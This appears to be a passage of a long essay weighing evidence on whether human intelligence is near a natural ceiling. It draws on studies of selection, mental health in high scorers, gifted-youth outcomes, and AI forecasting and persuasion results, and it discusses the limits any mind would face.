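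The difference comes from people who have children very young. Women had their first child about seven months later for each SD increase in their score. When Kong and colleagues ignored children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the link between women's scores and their number of children disappeared. Most of the effect remained among women with the same amount of education, so university keeping people from starting a family doesn't fully explain it.

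This decline was about 16 times as fast as the rise in the education score that Akbari and colleagues found in ancient DNA. If it continued, it would cancel 10,000 years of that rise in a little over 600 years. The comparison is rough because the two studies calculated their scores differently.

The practical effect so far is tiny. The Icelandic score explained only 3.74% of the differences in schooling, so a fall of 0.010 SD corresponds to about two and a half days less education per decade. Kong and colleagues think the full genetic influence on education could be declining two or three times as fast as the score, but even then the loss would be less than a month of education per decade. Over the same period, Icelanders received much more schooling. ZME Science quotes Kari Stefansson, who led the research with Kong, as saying that education levels have risen for decades despite this selection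 because people control the education system.

The Icelandic data show that selection does not always favour what people value. Icelanders with higher scores lived longer, smoked less and had healthier levels of blood fats, but left fewer descendants. The score is for education rather than intelligence, so this does not show that Icelanders are becoming less intelligent. But if selection can work against variants that are associated with health and education, there is no reason to assume that it has pushed intelligence as high as it could go.

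### Are humans barely smart enough?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom claims that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. He reasons that because intelligence rose slowly and civilisation developed quickly, the first species smart enough to build cities and computers would do so long before evolution could make it much smarter. Similarly, the first aeroplane was only just good enough to fly. The Wright brothers' machine covered 37 metres on its first flight in 1903.

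Part of this is well supported. People today are probably not vastly smarter than the first farmers, even if the ancient-DNA results reflect a real increase in intelligence, because farming began less than 500 generations ago. It is harder to tell whether the first farmers were only just smart enough.

The timing of farming suggests that people were smart enough for it long before they began. People with skeletons much like ours lived 300,000 years ago, but farming appeared only in the last 12,000 years or so, and then independently in several parts of the world. Some of these populations, such as those in the Americas and the Near East, had been separate for thousands of years, so it would be a strange coincidence if each had crossed a threshold of intelligence at almost the same time. The end of the last ice age is a more likely trigger, since it brought a warmer and steadier climate. If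 so, earlier people lacked the right conditions or enough accumulated knowledge rather than intelligence.

But at the average rate at which human brains grew, 300,000 years is enough for an increase of only about half an SD. So humans could have passed the threshold long before the first farms and still be close to it. This estimate assumes that intelligence rose about as steadily as brain size, but selection can evidently work much faster when conditions change.

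We also don't know whether civilisation depends more on the average person or on a few exceptional ones. If everyone's IQ fell by 15 points, the share of people who reach today's 130 would drop from about 1 in 44 to 1 in 740. Among five million people, a common estimate of the world's population when farming began, that would still leave almost 7,000. If a few inventors are enough and everyone else can copy them, a less intelligent species might have built a civilisation more slowly. But the minimum average intelligence for civilisation could be much closer to the human average if most people have to be able to learn a trade, keep agreements and teach their children.

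Bostrom's claim is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is imprecise until someone specifies what "close" means. It is most useful as a reply to people who assume that humans must be near the limit of possible intelligence because no other species on Earth is smarter. The intelligence needed to start farming has no obvious connection with the highest level a brain could reach, so it would be surprising if the two were the same.

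## Does very high intelligence harm health or wellbeing?

If the human brain is close to its limit, the most intelligent people should show signs of strain. An engine may run for years at half its maximum speed but overheat within minutes near the top. Some psychologists think exceptionally intelligent people pay a similar price in anxiety, depression and illness. If such costs rose steeply at the top of the human range, brains much better than the best so far might not be viable, even if the right alleles could produce them. If very intelligent people are as healthy as everyone else, this argument for a nearby limit fails. (The trade-offs that held evolution back could still be real, because a drawback that mattered in a famine may not show up in modern health records.)

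### The Mensa survey

*High intelligence* (Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence of harm. The researchers emailed a questionnaire to members of American Mensa, which admits people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test, an IQ of about 130 or more. The 3,715 participants reported their own disorders, and the researchers compared the rates with national averages. Every condition they examined was more common among the participants. They proposed that highly intelligent people react more intensely to the world, which makes them prone to worry (a "hyper brain") and to overactive immune responses (a "hyper body").

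Few people eligible for Mensa join, and those who do may not be typical. In a statement quoted in PsyBlog's *Why Smart People Are Prone To Mental Illness*, Kinase Kolb says that just over 10% of Americans have a diagnosed anxiety disorder, compared with 20% of Mensa members. Suppose intelligence had no effect on anxiety, and 10% of everyone eligible for Mensa had a disorder. If those with a disorder were 2.25 times as likely as the rest to join and answer the survey, 20% of the respondents would have one.

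A plausible reason for such a difference is that parents and teachers often have a child's IQ tested because they have noticed behavioural problems. Troubled children are therefore more likely to find out that they qualify.

### Larger samples, opposite results

*High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using the UK Biobank, whose participants did not join because of their IQ. It compared 16,137 people who scored at least 2 SD above the British average with 236,273 who scored within 2 SD of it. Biobank volunteers are better off than most British people, so the researchers used census data to estimate the national average score.

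The table shows their results next to the Mensa figures, which come from Big Think's *Why highly intelligent people suffer from more mental and physical disorders*.

| Condition | Mensa members compared with the US average | High scorers in the UK Biobank compared with average scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 83% more likely | 31% lower odds |
| Mood disorders | 182% more likely | No significant difference in depression |
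| Allergies | 213% more likely (environmental) | 13% higher odds (any allergy) |
| Asthma | 108% more likely | No increase |
| ADHD | 80% more likely | Not tested |
| Autism | 20% more likely | Not tested |

The odds of a condition are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. If 10% of average scorers had an anxiety disorder and high scorers had 31% lower odds, about 7% of high scorers would have one.

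High scorers also felt less isolated, and their odds of post-traumatic stress disorder were 33% lower. But they had experienced less trauma, and their odds of having been abused as children were 38% lower. Childhood trauma may lower test scores, so intelligence may not be what protected them.

The Biobank had too few cases to give reliable results for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, anorexia or obsessive–compulsive disorder. It also relies on volunteers, and people with severe mental illness are less likely to volunteer.

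Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, studied 272,351 Norwegian men born in the 1970s, about 96% of those eligible, who took the military's intelligence tests at around age 18. They checked which of the men were diagnosed with a mental disorder in primary care between the ages of 36 and 40. The army grouped the test scores into nine levels, each 7.5 IQ points apart. In the lowest group, 30% of the men received such a diagnosis. The share fell at every level and reached 10% in the top group, roughly the top 4% of scorers.

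Each step up the scale was associated with 16% lower odds of a disorder. Part of this reflects education. Among brothers with the same level of education, each step was still associated with 10% lower odds, so family background can't explain the whole pattern. More intelligent men might be less willing to see a doctor, but Norwegians usually have to see one to get medication or sick leave.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the popular belief that extra ability becomes useless or harmful above an IQ of 100 or 120. The researchers used four studies that had followed 48,558 Americans and Britons from youth, and compared how well the data fit straight lines and curves that could level off or turn down. Most outcomes, including health, either improved steadily with ability or hardly depended on it. Nearly all the departures from a straight line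 were too small to matter in practice.

These studies are much better evidence than the Mensa survey, and they contradict it. But they don't rule out that intelligence itself does modest harm. People who carry few harmful mutations may have both better brains and better bodies, and their general good health could hide that harm.

### The possible exception of bipolar disorder

Bipolar disorder, in which people swing between depression and mania, may be an exception. MacCabe, Lambe and colleagues (2010) followed 713,876 Swedes for an average of nine and a half years after they finished compulsory school (*Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder*). Those whose grades were more than 2 SD above average were admitted to hospital with bipolar disorder at 3.8 times the rate of those with average grades. Students with the worst grades also had a higher rate, about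 1.9 times that of students with average grades.

The fourfold increase depends on only 12 patients among the 9,427 students with such high grades. At the average rate, about three would have fallen ill. The increase appeared only in men, although that could be chance. Students with a top grade in Swedish had nearly twice the risk, but there was no clear increase for mathematics or physics, which is odd if reasoning ability is the cause.

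Mild mania might also have helped some students work harder before anyone recognised their illness. When the researchers excluded people who were admitted to hospital within three years of their exams, the ratio fell to 1.35. With so few cases left, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.43 to 4.28.

*Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review, still treats bipolar disorder as the exception to gifted children's generally good mental health. But it bases this on two studies, including the Swedish one. Nordmo and colleagues found no clear increase in bipolar disorder and related conditions among their highest scorers. Any extra risk is small in absolute terms. In Sweden it came to about one additional hospital patient a year for every 10,000 students with top grades.

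Schizophrenia shows the opposite pattern. Using the same school records, MacCabe (2008) found that students with poor grades developed it at 3.9 times the usual rate.

### Short sight and allergies

The clearest physical drawback of high intelligence is short-sightedness. In the UK Biobank, high scorers had 93% higher odds of it than average scorers. If 30% of average scorers were short-sighted, about 45% of high scorers would be. More schooling raises the risk, but the odds were still 75% higher after Williams and colleagues accounted for this. They think shared genes explain most of the remaining link.

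Poor distance vision might have been a serious handicap for a hunter, but glasses correct it, and it isn't a sign that the brain is under strain. The increase in allergies is smaller and harder to interpret. High scorers had 25% higher odds of eczema, but they may be more likely to live in cities, notice symptoms early or have good access to doctors.

### Genes shared with autism and schizophrenia

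Even if very intelligent people are healthy on average, the alleles that raise intelligence might also raise the risk of certain disorders. Geneticists measure such links with the genetic correlation,

r = cov(A₁, A₂) / √(V₁V₂)

Here A₁ and A₂ are a person's genetic totals for two traits, V₁ and V₂ are their variances, and cov is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the two totals always rise together in proportion, and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other. Researchers can estimate the correlation from two separate groups of people by checking whether the alleles that raise one trait tend to raise the other.

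*Autism As a Disorder of High Intelligence* (Crespi, 2016) describes four studies that found positive genetic correlations between autism and measures of cognitive ability or education. *Autism and Intelligence*, an essay on the website LessWrong, cites values of 0.19 for verbal and numerical reasoning and 0.34 for education. *Polygenic and developmental profiles of autism differ by age at diagnosis* (Zhang, Grove and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2 for autism diagnosed early in life.

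These links are weak. If the genetic correlation between intelligence and autism is 0.2, a person whose genetic total for intelligence is 3 SD above average should have a genetic total for autism only 0.6 SD above average. The genetic correlation with schizophrenia is negative, so the same person would tend to have a below-average genetic risk of it. If high intelligence put a general strain on the brain, we would expect positive correlations with both disorders.

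### Is autism a disorder of high intelligence?

The positive correlation is puzzling because many autistic people score low on IQ tests. *A Study on the Peak‐to‐Valley Characteristics of Intellectual Structure in Low‐Functioning Children* cites American data in which 37.9% of autistic eight-year-olds had an intellectual disability. In the general population, about 2% of people have an IQ below 70.

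Bernard Crespi, an evolutionary biologist, suggests that autism often involves high but unbalanced intelligence. Autistic people tend to be good at finding a shape hidden in a complicated drawing, telling similar sounds apart and solving unfamiliar puzzles. They do less well on tasks that depend on language or acquired knowledge. Their brains tend to be large, with strong connections between neighbouring regions and weaker ones between distant regions. Crespi thinks some parts of the system may work so intensely that the others can't make good use of their output. He adds that the components of intelligence may depend on one another more at high levels of intelligence, where an imbalance would do more damage. If so, raising intelligence could become increasingly risky.

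*Autism and Intelligence* compares intelligence to a tower that needs a stronger foundation the taller it gets, and autism to the tower's collapse. In this model, someone with a strong foundation can be brilliant without being autistic, while a mutation or a difficult birth can weaken the foundation so much that even someone with low intelligence is autistic.

New mutations provide a simpler explanation for many of the low scores. The Transmitter's *Rare mutations in autism genes tied to intellectual disability* reports that autistic people with harmful new mutations tend to have lower IQs than those without them. In *Integrating de novo and inherited variants in 42,607 autism cases identifies mutations*, 88% of autistic people with a damaging variant in one of five well-established risk genes showed signs of cognitive impairment, compared with about half of the wider autistic sample. Common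 alleles could therefore raise IQ slightly while rare mutations lower it a lot. For example, if common alleles raised every autistic person's IQ by 4 points, but rare mutations lowered it by 40 points in a fifth of them, the whole group's average would still be 4 points below normal.

Mutations may explain only part of the lower average IQ among autistic people, because those without a known new mutation also score below average. The way doctors diagnose autism also contributes. A diagnosis requires significant difficulties in daily life, and intelligent people are better at working around them, so some autistic people with high IQs are never diagnosed and are missing from the statistics.

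Some evidence counts against Crespi's account. The Transmitter's *Study finds weak genetic link between autism and intelligence* describes research in which autism-like traits had a genetic correlation of 0.27 with low IQ. Crespi would predict the reverse, although language problems may have lowered the children's test scores. His theory also implies that autistic people should have unusually intelligent parents. *Autism and Intelligence* discusses a 2019 study by Gardner and colleagues in which the fathers of autistic people without an intellectual disability had almost the same range of IQs as other fathers. The fathers of those with an intellectual disability tended to score lower.

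Highly intelligent parents are perhaps 10 to 20% more likely than others to have a severely affected autistic child, though this estimate from the essay is uncertain. We would expect a larger increase if the human brain became unstable near the top of its range. But the study grouped together all fathers in the top tenth, so it can't rule out a sharper rise among the most intelligent few.

Crespi may be right about some autistic people. His account is hard to test, though, because almost any mixture of strong and weak abilities could count as an imbalance.

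### Inherited diseases as a by-product

Hills and Hertwig cite a 2006 hypothesis about Ashkenazi Jews that involves a more specific harm. The alleles that supposedly make people with one copy more intelligent cause serious illness in children with two. Supporters of the hypothesis think carriers did better in the skilled occupations open to Jews in medieval Europe.

Chance is a simpler explanation for why the alleles became common. In 2014 Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated from 128 complete genomes that the Ashkenazi population had shrunk to the equivalent of about 350 people some 600 to 800 years ago. In such a small group, a few large families can make a rare allele common whether or not it is useful. Supporters reply that several of the diseases affect the same chemical pathway in nerve cells, which would be a surprising coincidence. But nobody has shown that healthy carriers are more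 intelligent. Even if they are, that would not show that the thousands of common variants with tiny effects on intelligence cause similar harm.

### Ten standard deviations above average

Studies of people 2 or 3 SD above average can't show that an intelligence 10 SD above average would be safe. On a bell curve, people above 2 SD have an average IQ of about 136, and only 1 in 17 of them is above 3 SD. The high scorers in the UK Biobank are therefore mostly like people at any large university.

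A cost could also be too small to notice within this range and still become serious further out. Suppose that health, measured in SD, depends on intelligence x according to

health = 0.3x − 0.03x²

Suppose a person 2 SD above average in intelligence is 0.48 SD above average in health, instead of the 0.6 SD that a straight line would predict. The curvature would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in health, so researchers could reasonably call it unimportant. Yet on the same curve, health would peak at 5 SD, return to average at 10 SD and get worse from there. Height is a real example, since men 2 SD taller than average are usually healthy, but Robert Wadlow, at 13 SD, needed leg braces.

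Any harm would also depend on how someone became so intelligent. Repairing harmful mutations might improve the rest of the body as well, whereas doubling the size of the brain would make it use more energy and lengthen its connections. Nearly all the very intelligent people in these studies owe their ability to ordinary combinations of alleles, so their health is a poor guide to the effects of either change.

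Even clear evidence that high intelligence harms people would matter little for machines. A computer has no immune system to overreact and no eyes to become short-sighted, and its designers can change a part that causes trouble without waiting for evolution. More capable machines may develop their own faults, but engineers will have to find those by testing machines.

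## Does more intelligence stop paying off near the top of the human range?

High intelligence seems to do people little harm, but it may also bring them less than we would expect. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that if the brain alone decided how well someone solves problems, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

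Chollet thinks the environment holds people back. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Chollet sees no sign that today's opportunities exceed what people's brains can handle. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while every other machine runs at its old pace. He expects an AI with a superhuman brain, put in a human body today, to achieve no more than a smart person.

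Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. But nobody has measured how close humans are to that bound. A limit on how efficiently a mind learns also wouldn't limit how much it knows. If two students learn equally well from each book, the one who reads a thousand times as many will still know far more.

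Yudkowsky replies that even the greatest geniuses had ordinary human brains. Einstein's was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast. It also can't have contained a complex new mechanism. If a mechanism needed ten genetic variants, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (0.5¹⁰), too rare a combination for natural selection to refine the parts. Complex mechanisms in the brain must therefore be nearly universal, and people differ mostly in smaller ways.

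He adds that Chollet's reasoning would rule out things that have happened. It would imply that people couldn't walk on the Moon, since the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. It would also imply that AlphaGo Zero couldn't work out the theory of Go alone and then beat the champions, since no human could, but it did so in three days.

These examples show that the achievements of the smartest people don't set a general limit. They are weaker evidence that a smarter mind would be more powerful in practice. The Moon landing owed as much to accumulated culture as to individual brains, which is close to Chollet's point. A Go program can practise without waiting for anything in the outside world.

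### Ten more IQ points within the top 1%

If more intelligence stopped helping near the top of the human range, people at the 99.9th percentile should achieve no more than people at the 99th. Researchers can check this with the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. Its participants took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at about age 13, and the researchers followed those who scored in the top 1% for their age.

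David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues divided participants into quarters by score and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. The top quarter's odds of earning a doctorate, securing a patent, or publishing a scientific article or a literary work were roughly three to five times the bottom quarter's. If scores follow a bell curve, typical members of the top and bottom quarters would be only about ten IQ points apart.

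An odds ratio of three raises the rate of a common outcome by a smaller factor than the rate of a rare one. If 20% of the bottom quarter earned doctorates, about 43% of the top quarter would, which is roughly twice the rate. If 5% of the bottom quarter held patents, about 14% of the top quarter would, which is nearly three times the rate.

In 2008 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow found that, among participants with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 still tended to produce more patents and scientific publications. This suggests that the more able students didn't do better simply because they got into better universities. Ambition and family support could explain some of the remaining difference.

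There is no sign that intelligence stops paying off within the top 1%. Brown and colleagues also looked for a threshold and found no sign of one. These results don't refute Chollet's weaker claim that power fails to rise in proportion to intelligence, which is hard to test because IQ has no true zero. Some of the rewards also depend on being smarter than one's rivals. If everyone became smarter, universities wouldn't offer more professorships, so the advantage of being smarter than one's rivals may exceed the benefit of everyone becoming smarter.

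### Errors that nobody can avoid

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, but think there are few real-world mental tasks at which it will far outperform people, as it does in chess. They attribute its lead in chess to speed, which they think doesn't matter for most other work. They argue that in many tasks the best people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error, which comes from chance in the events themselves.

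Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at either task, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. On a podcast from EFF, a digital-rights group, Narayanan added that doctors are limited by what medical research has discovered, not by how fast they think.

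A fair coin is the simplest case of irreducible error. A superintelligence that knows only the results of earlier tosses can't expect to beat a child who always guesses heads and is right about half the time. Chess, by contrast, involves no chance, and the best programs turned out to be hundreds of rating points above the world champion.

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p and someone forecasts q, the expected score is

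p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the error no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% has one of 0.25. Most of the error comes from chance, so even a large difference in skill has only a small effect on the score.

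But the true chance depends on what a forecaster knows and can work out. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that lands in a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails. A statistical rule that only counts heads and tails will put the chance of heads at one-third on every toss, as if the order were random. A person notices the pattern and predicts every toss. Someone who measured a fair coin's spin with a high-speed camera might also predict how it would land. The best humans' errors therefore include those caused by any patterns they have missed, and we can't tell from their scores how much of the error is irreducible.

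Ordinary forecasters clearly miss patterns. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting contests, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. Someone who had seen only the regular forecasters might have attributed much of their error to chance.

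### Machines draw level in forecasting

The website Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI programs predict events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Many earlier claims that AI had matched the best forecasters came instead from tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus results, warns that in such tests the answer may have been in a model's training data or in a search result.

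AI programs have improved quickly in the live contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best programs with ten professional forecasters, using a score where zero means a tie. The team's average score per question was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, but four of them still ranked above every individual program.

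An AI also won the summer Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

ForecastBench, a separate test, also suggests a tie. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters'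 predictions, but the objection is sound, and the institute itself lists the old baseline as a weakness.

Market prices may be a better guide to the limit. Some ForecastBench questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 of the human and machine forecasters with enough of these questions to test did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, since the price may already be close to the best possible forecast. It could also mean that thousands of traders together know more than any single forecaster so far.

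Betting results hint that market prices leave room for better forecasts. The Hindustan Times article reports that a developer behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and when many people bet, the luckiest will look skilled even if they aren't.

So far, these results match what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. A critic's essay, *AI is not normal technology*, treats their forecasting prediction as falsified or soon to be, but matching the best people isn't meaningfully outperforming them. We would also see a tie if AI were about to go far beyond the best people. If the programs stay at about the professionals' level for several years while improving at other things, that will be good evidence of a nearby limit.

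The comparison will be complicated because people use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. AI may also still be behind on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that AI did significantly worse on these about a year earlier. Experts still thought it worse than top superforecasters at them. Such questions matter most to people making decisions, because they are about what would follow from a choice.

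### Debate champions against a chatbot

AI is now clearly better than people at persuasion, though only in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated.

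The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers among 1,154 members of the public who had competed in a persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
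| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI with human message length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They gave more facts afterwards, but the improvement in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance.

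The AI beat the debaters by several points, even though persuaders within each human group differed surprisingly little, with a pooled SD of about 0.7 points. At least in this case, similar performance among the best people was a poor guide to how much better a machine could do.

The AI won by writing more. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people argue about as well as anyone could in a message that short, or these AI models may have been no better than people at arguing so briefly. But the result contradicts their view that speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess.

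Adding facts can't keep making an AI more persuasive forever. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, and was roughly four points more persuasive. If each further four points also required three times as many claims, the next four would take about 114 per conversation, and the listener would have to follow them all. Persuasion may be limited more by the listener's attention than by the persuader's intelligence. Participants were also poor at telling true claims from false ones, so an argument's persuasiveness is weak evidence of its quality.

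Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The experiment still doesn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, because people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar experiment with a £20 bonus for that reason.

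The effects also faded. When the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### What a mind without a brain could add

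Experts build up a store of patterns and learn to imagine how a situation will develop. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala examines whether AI could improve on both. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other experts, found that the scenarios they imagine rarely involve more than about three factors and six steps. A weather model, by comparison, tracks millions of variables through thousands of steps. Sotala concludes that prediction has limits but AI could still substantially improve on human thinking.

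A forecaster can't read every relevant document, so they have to use judgement where they lack information. Telling the Future estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results published in Amharic.

A surgeon's skill takes years to teach and disappears when the surgeon dies, but developers can copy a trained program in minutes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that growth continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today.

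More copies don't necessarily perform better, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's loss to slow human communication, which machines could partly avoid. But large groups of machines can also do poorly. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 AI programs scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best programs alone.

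**Speed.** Chollet's conveyor belt has a precise counterpart in computing, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a project is thinking and the thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and experiments take up the other 10%. Thinking a thousand times as fast would make the whole project only about ten times as fast. If experiments take up half the time, faster thinking can at most double the project's speed.

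Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, progress might be 50 times as fast. By this formula, that means only about 2% of the work couldn't be sped up. Chollet would presumably put that share much higher. The share is surely higher in drug research than in mathematics. It isn't fixed, because a smarter mind might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them.

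### Limits on any mind

Yudkowsky accepts that even the smartest possible mind couldn't expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. These limits are a long way off. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the 20 watts the brain uses could in theory erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The brain's synapses pass on perhaps 10¹⁵ signals a second. That several-million-fold gap suggests that physics allows much more efficient thinking than the brain's, though a signal isn't the same thing as an erased bit.

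Some limits are much closer because certain problems get harder so quickly as they grow. Suppose a planner finds the best selection from 50 parcels by checking every combination. Each extra parcel doubles the work, so a computer a million times as fast could handle only 70 parcels in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Cleverer methods can often find a good selection much sooner, so the limit applies to finding the perfect answer by brute force. No general method exists for some other problems, such as telling whether any given program will ever stop.

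Weather forecasting has a similar problem. Small errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Very small errors grow faster than that, so the real gain would be smaller. A superintelligence might predict next week's weather much better than we do and still know almost nothing about the weather on a particular afternoon next year.

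We don't always know which limits are real. Many computer scientists believe that some logic puzzles must take exponentially longer to solve as they get bigger, a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. If one of them proves correct, some problems that seemed out of reach for any mind may be easier than we thought.
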